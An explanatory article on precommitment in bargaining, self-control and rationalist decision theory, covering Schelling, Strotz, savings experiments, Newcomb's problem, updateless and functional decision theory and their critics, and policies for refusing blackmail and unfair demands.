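# Precommitment in rationalist decision theory, and defenses against acausal blackmail

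## What a precommitment is and how to make one hold

Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to an action or policy, so that one will follow it even if one later prefers not to. A negotiator who publicly swears never to go above a certain price is precommitting, and so is a smoker who gives a friend $500 to keep if she lights another cigarette. Economists began to study the practice in the 1950s, both as a bargaining tactic and as a remedy for weak will. From about 2008, writers on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making, applied the idea to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. They wanted to know how an agent fares when others can predict its choices, and whether it could act as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make. They also applied the answers to blackmail, including blackmail by "Roko's basilisk", an imagined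 future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it.

Binding oneself can be useful because options have effects even when nobody takes them. Other people act on their guesses about what one might do, and a later self may take an option that the present self would rather it never had. For someone who chooses alone and whose preferences don't change, an extra option can do no harm, because one can always leave it unused. These effects resolve a dilemma that Andreou describes in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*: a commitment to the option one prefers anyway looks redundant, and a commitment to any other option looks irrational.

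"Precommitment" has three senses, which differ in whom the commitment is meant to influence. In bargaining, the commitment is aimed at an opponent, who gives way on seeing that the committed party cannot. In self-control, it is aimed at one's own later self. In rationalist writing and some writing about AI, to precommit often means to fix one's disposition, or source code in the case of a program, so that anyone who predicts one's behaviour will expect the commitment to be kept.

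### Binding oneself against an opponent

The bargaining sense of precommitment goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he asked how two sides settle on a price when a range of prices would suit both. Each side would rather concede within that range than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so no price in the range is a natural stopping point. Schelling's answer was that one side wins by giving up its freedom to concede. The essay became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, and he later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the work started from the idea of commitment.

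His main example is a house worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little, since the seller knows it is false. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $16,500, the house would then cost him $21,500, which is more than it is worth to him. He would rather walk away, and he can prove this by showing the seller the contract. A seller who would have accepted $16,000 rather than lose the sale now has no reason to hold out for more.

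The same logic is easier to see in the game of Chicken. Ann and Bob drive straight at each other, and each must either swerve or keep going. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Ann goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Ann expects Bob to swerve, she does best to go straight, which gets her +1 instead of 0. If she expects him to go straight, she does best to swerve, which gets her −1 instead of −10. The same is true for Bob. So there are two stable outcomes in which one driver yields for certain, and the payoffs don't determine which driver that is. Ann can shout that she will never swerve, but Bob has no reason to believe her, because swerving would still be her better choice if he kept going.

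Suppose Ann pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where Bob can see. She can no longer swerve, which rules out two of the four outcomes. Bob must now choose between −1 and −10, so he swerves, and Ann gets +1, the best result in the table. Schelling described a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop, and compared the tactic to the "last clear chance" doctrine in accident law, which concerns who was last able to prevent the collision. A bargainer who commits leaves the other side with the last chance to prevent the bad outcome.

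Bob should swerve even if he isn't certain that Ann will go straight, as long as he thinks the chance is more than one in ten. Let p be the probability he gives to her going straight. Swerving is then worth −p to him, and going straight is worth (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. The two are equal at p = 0.1. If the payoff from a crash were −100 instead of −10, the threshold would be one in a hundred. How credible a commitment must be (that is, how good the other party's reasons for believing it must be) therefore depends on how much they would lose by wrongly doubting it.

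Throwing away the steering wheel works only if the wheel is hard to replace. If Bob knew of a spare in the glove compartment, the commitment would fail. Contracts are weaker than they look because the parties can agree to cancel them. In the house example, as Schelling pointed out, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party should accept, because he will collect nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The buyer has then only shifted the haggling to the seller and the third party. He can guard against this by betting with someone who is hard to reach, or with so many people that buying them all off costs too much.

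The other side must also see the commitment and believe it. If Ann throws out her wheel in the dark, she gains nothing and can no longer steer. Much of Schelling's essay is about ways to make a commitment visible. Union leaders who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 may stir up their members until management can see that the leaders would lose their posts by accepting less. A government can negotiate under a law that its legislature will not reconvene in time to change. Either can also stake its reputation, but only if outsiders will learn both what it demanded and what it got, so an opponent may insist on secret talks. A commitment to a principle also holds better than a commitment to a number. Few people would believe that a negotiator will never move from $2.07½ an hour, but they might believe a commitment to "cost-of-living increases" that come out at $2.07½. An opponent can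 weaken that commitment by arguing that the principle, properly read, permits a concession.

Finally, the commitment must come before the other side has made its own. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. There the first person to name a price with those words wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. If the two bargain by letter, however, each may have committed to a price before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale. Being out of reach can also be an advantage, because a party who is known to receive no messages cannot be deterred by news of the other's commitment. A later section discusses what happens when both drivers throw out their wheels.

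Real commitments are seldom absolute. Schelling observed that they are hard to establish and that neither side can tell exactly how strong they are. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models this imperfect commitment formally. A party's power to commit comes from the penalty for backing down and depends on what each side has demanded. When that penalty becomes very high, the model predicts a single outcome, the Kalai solution, which divides the gains from agreement in fixed proportions. Strong commitment on both sides therefore need not mean that one of them takes everything, although the model also has equilibria in which agreement comes late.

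A party can meet these conditions whether or not its aims are decent. A blackmailer can use the same devices to make a threat believable, and a victim can use them to make refusal certain.

### Binding a later self

In the classic example of self-control, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering for the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) opens with lines from that passage of the *Odyssey* and gives the problem a mathematical form.

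Strotz supposed that people give less weight to a pleasure the further off it is. Someone who divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives might be offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. Today the first is worth 100/31, about 3.2, and the second 110/32, about 3.4, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/2, or 55, so she takes the $100. She reverses her plan because the rewards are now closer, though she has learned nothing new and her tastes have not changed in any way she could not foresee. Strotz proved that plans are safe from such reversals only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion with every unit of time, as in compound interest.

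According to Strotz, a person who foresees the reversal has two remedies. She can precommit, either by removing the later option or by arranging a penalty for taking it. Or she can plan consistently, which means giving up the ideal plan for the best one she will actually carry out. Strotz thought precommitment was the better remedy in a world without surprises. In the real world, people also give something up to keep their options open, because they do not know what they will want or what opportunities will arise.

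Schelling (1982) also observed, in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, that people manage themselves much as they would manage somebody else, for example by putting the alarm clock across the room. He would have paid extra for a hotel room with the television disconnected, knowing that he would otherwise stay up for the late film. Such a device must be hard to undo and in place before the temptation arrives, but unlike a commitment in bargaining, it works even if nobody else sees it or believes in it.

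Field experiments have tested whether people want such devices and whether the devices help. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), worked with a rural bank in the Philippines and surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients, whom they had randomly assigned to three groups. Marketers visited one group to offer a new savings account and another only to encourage saving in ordinary accounts. The control group got no visit. The new account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one and differed only in that clients chose a date or a target sum and could not withdraw their money until they reached it, except in emergencies such as illness or a death in the family.

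Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28.4%) accepted, although all the account gave them was a restriction. Women whose survey answers showed the pattern Strotz described, impatient about the present but patient about the future, were about 16 percentage points more likely to accept. After twelve months, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group. The difference was only about $8, but it equaled 81% of what clients had held at the start.

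The average is less certain than it sounds. It reached statistical significance only at the 90% level, and the difference from the group that received encouragement alone was not significant. Half of the new accounts never grew beyond the opening deposit of 100 pesos. Because a few large savers can shift an average considerably, Ashraf and colleagues also counted how many clients had increased their savings by any amount. That share was clearly higher among clients offered the account, by about 10 percentage points over the control group and 6 over the encouraged group. The lock seems to have helped a minority of clients.

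Later work is less encouraging about how well people choose their own commitments. John, in *When Commitment Fails*, offered Filipino savers an account with regular instalments and let them set their own penalty for missing them. It raised average savings about three times as much as an account that only restricted withdrawals. But 55% of those who signed up defaulted and lost the equivalent of one or two days' wages, according to *Do You Know Your Future Self?*, Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the study. John also reviewed other experiments with commitment devices and found that participants in many of them had failed at similar rates. People probably overrated their self-control and so chose penalties too small to hold them. This is the worst outcome for a commitment, since the person pays the penalty and still does what they had committed not to do. The house buyer would be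 in the same position if he staked only $1,000, because the seller could still hold out for $18,000 and the buyer would pay $19,000 in all.

Signing up also doesn't prove that a person understands her own weakness. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports a gym experiment in which about half of the people who accepted contracts to exercise more also accepted contracts to exercise less. It estimates that offering the contracts left people worse off on balance. Other people who might benefit from precommitment never try it. *Essays on Precommitment* (Kristal, 2022) reports experiments in which people thought less of someone who reached a goal by precommitment than of someone who used willpower, and suggests that this discourages people from precommitting.

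### Binding oneself before a prediction

The remaining sense of the word matters when there is a predictor, an agent that forecasts another agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the other agent chooses. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) state it as follows in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

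The two leading theories of rational choice disagree about what to do. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn it had taken. Learning that it had taken only box B would mean a 99% chance that the million is there, so the expected value of that choice is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes leaves a 1% chance of the million plus a certain $1,000, for an expected value of $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes only box B, and would do so with any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

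Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. Let q be the probability that it contains the million. Taking only box B is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. A CDT agent therefore takes both, but the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this, so the agent typically gets $1,000.

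But suppose someone offers the CDT agent, on the day before the prediction, a device that will force it to take one box. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the agent would eagerly accept. Binding itself now causally affects the contents of box B, because the predictor has not yet made its prediction. The agent expects $990,000 with the device and only $11,000 without it, since it knows that it will take both boxes if left free. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the device. If the same device is offered an hour after the prediction, the agent will refuse it even for free, because being forced to take one box can then only cost it $1,000.

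This reversal differs from the one Strotz studied. The saver who takes her $100 early has come to weigh the present more heavily. The CDT agent wants money just as much throughout, but reverses because its actions can no longer influence some events that they could have influenced earlier.

Whether a CDT agent would accept a way to commit itself also distinguishes Newcomb's problem from cases that only resemble it. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Giving up smoking would be evidence that one doesn't have the lesion, but a CDT agent would turn down a device that forced it to quit, because the device would not affect the lesion. In Newcomb's problem the agent would accept the device if it were offered early enough to change what the predictor does.

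What should count as a device is less clear. LessWrong's wiki entry *Pre-Commitment* distinguishes "formal" precommitment, such as leaving a deposit, making a public statement or rewriting one's source code, from "effective" precommitment. The second kind rests on the idea that in a deterministic world an agent is already committed to whatever it will do, and that a predictor with enough detail could work out what that is. On this view, the formal kind is just easier to predict. A private decision would then be enough to win the million if the predictor can read it and the agent follows through. These two conditions closely resemble Schelling's requirements that the opponent believe the commitment and that the bargainer be unable to escape it.

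A CDT agent has trouble following through on a plan to take one box in Newcomb's problem. It can decide on Monday to take one box, but if nothing holds it to that decision, it will take both on Tuesday for the extra $1,000. A good predictor will foresee this on Monday. To bind itself, the agent needs a physical restraint, a penalty of more than $1,000 or a change to its own code, in place before the predictor examines it. If it first learns of the problem when the boxes are already in front of it, it will see no benefit in any commitment it can still make.

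## Acting on the commitment one would have made

An agent that meets a predictor without warning has had no chance to precommit. The hitchhiker in a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit is in this position. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, he is dying in the desert, and death would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. A driver offers to take him to the city if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and give it to her. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once he is safe in the city, should he pay?

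A CDT agent doesn't pay, because paying can no longer cause the rescue. An EDT agent doesn't pay either, because it already knows it is in the city, so paying would only be evidence that it had lost $1,000. Both agents can foresee this while they are still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay. The driver almost always detects a false promise and leaves them there. Either agent would have bought a device that forced it to pay, if one had been available.

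### The updateless rule

The hitchhiker can get the same result without a device if he chooses in a different way. Updatelessness means choosing the policy (a full plan that says what to do after each possible observation) that looks best from one's beliefs before an observation, and keeping to it afterwards. In symbols, the agent picks the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

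The sum runs over all possible worlds w. P(w) is the agent's prior probability for w, from before the observation, and U(w, π) is how well the agent does in w if its policy is π. The policy affects U through both what the agent does and what an accurate predictor expects it to do. An ordinary agent would first replace P(w) with the probability of w given everything it has seen, and then choose a single act.

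For the hitchhiker, there are two worlds to consider. Assume that the driver errs equally often about honest and dishonest promises:

| Policy | She reads him correctly (99%) | She misreads him (1%) | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay on arrival** | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| **Don't pay** | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$990,000 |

An updateless hitchhiker therefore pays, even after he is out of the desert. With these stakes, paying is the better policy as long as the driver predicts even slightly better than chance. The hitchhiker keeps comparing policies by the beliefs he started with, but he can still use what he learns, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations.

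Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, is a harder case because the agent, unlike the hitchhiker, must decide whether to pay when it knows it will get nothing in return. An honest predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails. An updateless agent hands over the $100 because, before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

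Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that a simple card game has the same structure. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs her 25 cents if Bob says one half. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose a dollar each time she draws a high one. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents a game on average, while always hiding costs her 25. To keep her high cards secret, she must also hide low cards, even though she would prefer to show them once she has drawn them.

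Demski and Garrabrant describe updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, as doing "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace it to two ideas. The first is to choose policies instead of acts. The second is to treat a choice as the output of an algorithm, so that the choices of exact copies depend on it too. This matters even when there is nothing to observe. Suppose an agent and its exact copy must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. A CDT agent assigns a fixed probability p to its copy's cooperating. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects, and so does the copy. A UDT agent reasons that one algorithm produces both choices, so only the matching outcomes are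 possible, and it cooperates because 2 is better than 1.

FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, is built around this second idea. An FDT agent chooses the best output for its decision procedure, wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a rule for choosing acts, although they prefer a version that chooses policies and say the difference matters only in certain multi-agent problems. FDT is also updateless, since it may give weight to worlds that the agent's observations rule out. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) accordingly treats it as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality. The two parts are separable, since an updateless agent with CDT's view of causes would pay the driver but still defect against a copy that already exists.

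### Whether this is still precommitment

An updateless agent acts as if it had committed itself, without signing a contract or throwing away a steering wheel. In the LessWrong wiki's terms, its precommitment is "effective" rather than "formal", since it rests only on the agent being predictable. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent does not need to bind itself. If precommitting to an act is rational, they argue, then behaving predictably as though one had precommitted should be rational too, and it avoids the foresight and expense that real precommitments require. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this "costless commitment", because an agent facing an accurate predictor can treat its own reasoning as if it were a public promise. This works only if the other party can predict the agent. Schelling's house buyer would still need his bet, because the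 seller could not read his mind.

The argument also has a gap, because signing a binding contract in the desert would cause the rescue, whereas paying in the city causes only a loss. So one can agree that binding oneself is rational but deny that paying is. MacAskill (2019) takes this view in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He would judge acts and dispositions separately, each by its own effects, so the hitchhiker is right to be the kind of person who pays even though paying is a mistake.

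*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, posted by Schmied in July 2026, proposes a similar truce. A person makes one "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. From then on, she acts much as an FDT agent would, but she need not call each act rational. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study when to make one's future self choose irrationally. Schmied offers this mainly to make the advice easier to accept, and thinks the reframing ultimately fails because a full justification requires saying what the unobserved alternatives are. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objected that it is too early to give up on a better account of rationality, under which one would always do what is rational.

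Much of this dispute is about the word "rational", since the driver gets her $1,000 on either account. A more practical question is whether a person can make such a commitment just by deciding to. Schmied compares making one to telling oneself to get up early, and accepts that only experience could show whether the commitment would hold when one's life was at stake. Many of the Filipino savers in John's study defaulted, which gives some reason for doubt.

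A machine might do better by rewriting its code, and a CDT agent would want to. But it would not turn itself into an FDT agent, as Soares and Fallenstein show with the game against a copy. Suppose the copying happens at noon. At eleven o'clock, the agent can rewrite itself to cooperate, which will cause both versions to cooperate and earn it 2 instead of 1. At one o'clock, it can no longer affect the copy, so it sees no benefit in a rewrite and defects. More generally, a CDT agent that rewrites itself today will take account only of predictions that the rewrite can still affect. It will take one box if the predictor examines it tomorrow, but both boxes if the predictor examined it yesterday.

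The age of the predictor's information matters here, not the date of the forecast. If a predictor stole a copy of the agent's original code and used it years later, the rewritten agent would still regard that forecast as out of its control. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a blackmailer has such a copy, and the CDT agent would turn down a patch that made it refuse to pay. It might even spend money to avoid the patch. Schmied thinks this problem hardly arises for humans, because nobody modeled them closely enough before they committed.

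### The bomb and other tests

MacAskill designed a case called Bomb to show how large a sacrifice the updateless rule can require. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, which will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left only if it predicted that the agent would take Right, and it errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice can't affect its reputation or any later prediction.

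FDT recommends taking Left and burning to death. An agent with that policy will almost always find Left empty and save $100, so the policy is better when judged in advance, unless the agent values its life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one.

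In comments on MacAskill's draft, Demski replied that a policy should be judged by the odds under which the agent adopted it. He compared objecting to the bomb to objecting to an excellent bet because it happened to lose. Paying the driver in the city also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, so anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay must allow exceptions to the principle. Bomb shows how much harm a policy of taking Left can do in the rare case where it goes wrong, but not that the policy is a bad one to adopt. People who accept the calculation can still disagree about whether the policy should bind someone who is looking at the bomb.

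MacAskill says that the predictor simulated the agent, but not what the simulated agent saw, and this detail also matters. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb, and an updateless agent survives. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real person. A commenter on MacAskill's critique who thinks in terms of UDT conceded that someone who cares only about "me", whichever of the two that is, would take Right, and that UDT can't accommodate such selfishness because it ranks whole histories of the world.

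The verdict also depends on near-certainty about the predictor. An agent that values its life at $10 million should plan to take Left only if it thinks the chance of encountering a bomb under that plan is below one in 100,000. A real person could hardly be that sure of a stranger's note, so even an updateless person should probably plan to take Right.

Schwarz is just as critical in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and he calls some of the theory's recommendations "insane". In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, for example, FDT tells the agent to leave the extra $1,000 behind even though she can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this is the same choice the hitchhiker faces, with the visible million in place of the rescue. They suspect that people judge the two differently only because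 of how the stories are told.

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that FDT agents end up better off. According to Schwarz, that depends on whether one compares agents within a situation or over a lifetime. Once in any one of these situations, a CDT agent gets more than an FDT agent would. FDT agents may do better over a lifetime, because predictors offer them better situations, but they would do worse in a world that punished them for following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such worlds as unfair, because outcomes there depend on how an agent decides rather than on what it does. Schwarz replies that they have no independent test of fairness. He also points out that changing an agent's preferences can have the same effect as changing its decision theory. A hitchhiker who hates breaking his word enough will pay under CDT, and the driver will be able to tell that he will.

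FDT faces a problem that updatelessness alone does not. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing follows if we assume that the choice and the prediction both depend on the agent's decision procedure. But it is often unclear when that assumption holds. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Her forecasts may be good, but she is not running anyone's decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. FDT also requires the agent to suppose that a fixed mathematical function has an output other than its actual one. Schwarz notes that under ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they lack a satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions, and regard this as the theory's main drawback.

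### Which earlier beliefs to use

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. Yet he knows that he exists, and nothing he does now could change that. The recommendation makes sense only if he ignores this knowledge, and he has no obvious reason to do so.

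The updateless rule needs a prior, and the formula does not specify which one. Paying in counterfactual mugging is worth $4,950 to someone who knows which predictor is coming but not how the coin will land. Suppose we use an earlier prior, from when the agent thought it equally likely to meet a second predictor instead. This one also tosses a coin, and on heads it gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. A policy of paying is now worth half of $4,950, or $2,475, and a policy of refusing is worth half of $5,000, or $2,500. With this prior, the agent should refuse, even though it has in fact met the first predictor.

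Sometimes an agent was never in a position to weigh the bet without knowing the result. For example, the predictor could use a distant digit of pi in place of a coin, with an odd digit counting as tails, and the agent might already know that digit when it hears of the offer. To work out what it would have committed to, the agent would then have to imagine not knowing the digit and decide what other knowledge to set aside along with it.

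An agent that goes back far enough also brings back its old mistakes. The policy that looked best to someone at age ten depends on a ten-year-old's picture of the world. If an agent sets aside everything it has learned, Schmied observes, it no longer knows even what kind of universe it is in. But if it sets aside too little, it has no reason to pay the driver once it reaches the city. An agent that fixes its policy early can influence more predictors, but it knows less when it chooses. This trade-off becomes more serious when several agents hurry to commit first.

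Demski and Garrabrant also argue that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, whereas real agents keep thinking of new possibilities. Someone who had never imagined a predictor, for example, has no earlier opinion about how to treat one.

In 2023, Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed a repair called "open-minded updatelessness". As Schmied describes it, the repair lets the agent learn a little, so that its past self's uninformed commitments do not trap it. Schmied doubts that it works. The agent could carry out such a repair by adding each new possibility to its old prior, as if it had been there from the start, and then choosing its policy again. But the agent must decide how much weight to give the new possibility, and by then it may already know how things turned out. A mugging victim who has just seen tails could decide that heads had never been very likely,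 and keep the $100.

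## Refusing blackmail without refusing offers, and the case of Roko's basilisk

A policy chosen in advance can also protect an agent from blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a case they call "mechanical blackmail". A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim, and a program that would publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, only the victim can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can predict perfectly whether he will pay, and she starts the program only if he will.

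CDT and EDT agents that receive the blackmail letter pay, because the program is already running and $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this, so she blackmails them both. An FDT agent considers what would follow from each output of its decision procedure. It refuses, because the blackmailer would start the program and collect $1,000 if the output were "pay", but would neither start it nor send the letter if the output were "refuse".

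A blackmailer who makes mistakes will sometimes start the program against someone who refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter. They add that the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. This must be a slip for 0.11%, since refusing would cost only $110 on average at the lower rate.

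Their figures leave out the opposite mistake, in which she spares someone who would have paid. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, includes it. Let e be the probability that she errs, whichever policy the victim has:

Average cost of paying = (1 − e) × $1,000

Average cost of refusing = e × $1,000,000

Refusing is better only when e is below 1/1001, or about 0.1%. For a demand d and a threatened harm D, the limit is d/(d + D). In the earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher demands $100 million and threatens a market crash that would cost each side $150 million. Refusing is then the better policy even if the researcher is wrong almost 40% of the time. Refusing is hardest to justify when the demand is small and the threatened harm is large.

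Mechanical blackmail is also unusually easy to deter, because the blackmailer risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000. She should go ahead only if she is more than 99.9% sure of payment. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a more dangerous case, in which Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can press a button that destroys $10,000 of his money at a cost of $500 to herself. Even if she always carries out the threat when Bob refuses, she profits on average whenever the chance that he pays is above one in three. Bob could raise her risk with a counterthreat. If he were certain to retaliate by destroying $2,000 of her money, that chance would have to be above five in seven. But others may find it hard to tell his preparations to retaliate from plans to make threats of his own.

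### Telling threats from offers

A useful test for whether to refuse a demand is whether the other party would do the harm even if it knew you would never yield. If it would not, the harm serves only to influence you, and being known to refuse removes the reason for it. If it would, refusing just brings the harm about. Mortgage lenders, for example, repossess the houses of people who don't pay, so a borrower who refused every demand with an unpleasant alternative would soon lose their home.

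A lender passes this test because it takes the house to recover its money, and would do so even if it knew the borrower would never pay. Robbers who can take the goods themselves also pass. Their victim loses the goods either way, and may avoid injury by handing them over. But if the goods are in a safe only the clerk can open, shooting the clerk gains the robbers nothing, so "open it or we shoot" is a threat.

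Blackmail can be either a threat or an offer. A demand for $1,000 to withhold embarrassing photographs is a threat if their owner would otherwise leave them in a drawer. If he would otherwise sell them to a newspaper for $500, he is offering the victim a chance to outbid the newspaper. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, Elhauge (2016) makes nearly the same distinction in law. He calls a threat "contrived" if the threatened act would not have happened if threats were impossible, and otherwise calls it a warning. Forbidding a warning hurts both sides, because the act then goes ahead and they lose the chance to make a deal they both prefer. Elhauge thinks the law is still right to forbid blackmail that is only a warning, because the deal hides information from other people who have an interest in it.

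A threatener may have reason to carry out even a contrived threat. Elhauge points out that making the threat can itself create that reason, for example by putting the threatener's reputation at stake. Suppose a gang burns down one shop to frighten the rest of the street. It might choose a shopkeeper it knows will never pay, so her refusal does not protect her. But if nobody on the street would ever pay, the gang would have no reason to burn anything. In such cases, refusal works when the whole group adopts it, but it can badly hurt a member who adopts it alone.

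The test compares a proposal with what would otherwise happen, and Nozick showed in 1969 that this baseline can be ambiguous. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning, whatever the slave does, promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs a certain task. Kiener, in *Coercion*, explains that this is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers not to be beaten. But preferences can't settle every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that customers would prefer free electricity, and by that standard a company that cuts off people who don't pay their bills is coercing them.

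The test for refusing blackmail depends on a prediction of what the other party would do, not on whether its behavior is moral. The slave owner would keep beating a slave who never yielded, so the slave does better to perform the task, even though the owner is plainly coercing him. The answer changes if the owner began the beatings to have something to bargain with, because he would have had no reason to begin if the slave were known never to bargain. The test therefore has to account for why the other party came to behave as it does, as well as what it would do now.

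The same point bears on a further objection. A driver should swerve for a boulder rolling down the road, because it will keep rolling whatever drivers do. But if people swerve for boulders, a threatener gains by becoming as unresponsive as one. Ann did this when she threw out her steering wheel, and a company does it when it sends a representative who has no authority to negotiate. The reply is that the driver's response should depend on how the boulder started rolling. If a landslide set it off, she should swerve. If someone pushed it because they expected drivers to swerve, she should treat it as a threat. This policy is consistent, but it requires the driver to tell the two cases apart, and anyone who pushes a boulder has good reason to make it look like a landslide.

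Yudkowsky uses a similar comparison in a reply quoted in *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, a post about voters who back a candidate they like less to punish one they like more. He says this looks like a threat, because the voters would have no reason to do it if the candidate they prefer were as unresponsive as a rock. But he concedes that the concept of a threat is "not theoretically solid", and he defines it in terms of fairness, which people also dispute.

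### A softer rule for unfair demands

Many demands are unfair without clearly being threats. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A CDT responder accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who knows this will offer next to nothing. A responder who rejects everything below $5 gives the proposer a reason to be fair, but both get nothing whenever they honestly disagree about what is fair.

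Yudkowsky's rule is to accept unfair proposals some of the time. If $5 is the fair share, the responder accepts a demand for $6 with a probability just under 5/6, and a demand for $7 with a probability slightly further below 5/7. The table shows the results if the responder takes off one percentage point for each dollar above $5:

| Proposer demands | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
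|---|---|---|---|
| **$5** | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| **$6** | 82.3% | $4.94 | $3.29 |
| **$7** | 69.4% | $4.86 | $2.08 |
| **$9** | 51.6% | $4.64 | $0.52 |

The more the proposer demands, the less he gets on average, so a proposer who knows the rule does best to ask for $5. Yudkowsky says the aim is to limit the damage from honest disagreements rather than to punish greed. If the proposer sincerely believes $6 is his fair share, the deal still fails about 18% of the time, which wastes $1.77 on average. If he believes it is $7, the average waste is $3.06. Outright refusal would waste all $10 in both cases.

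The rule also assumes there is only one proposal. If the responder will still accept $5 after rejecting a worse split, the proposer can start by demanding $9. He gets it about half the time and settles for $5 otherwise, for an average of about $7. The responder can prevent this by rejecting all later proposals too, but then she misses some good deals when the other side has changed its mind for honest reasons. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived the rule from first principles.

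The same method works against commitments. In the game of Chicken described earlier, both drivers get 0 if they both swerve. If Bob has thrown out his steering wheel, Ann can swerve with a probability just under 10/11. Bob then averages slightly less than 0, so he would have done better not to commit. Ann averages about −1.8, which is worse than the −1 she would get by always swerving but much better than the −10 she would get by never swerving.

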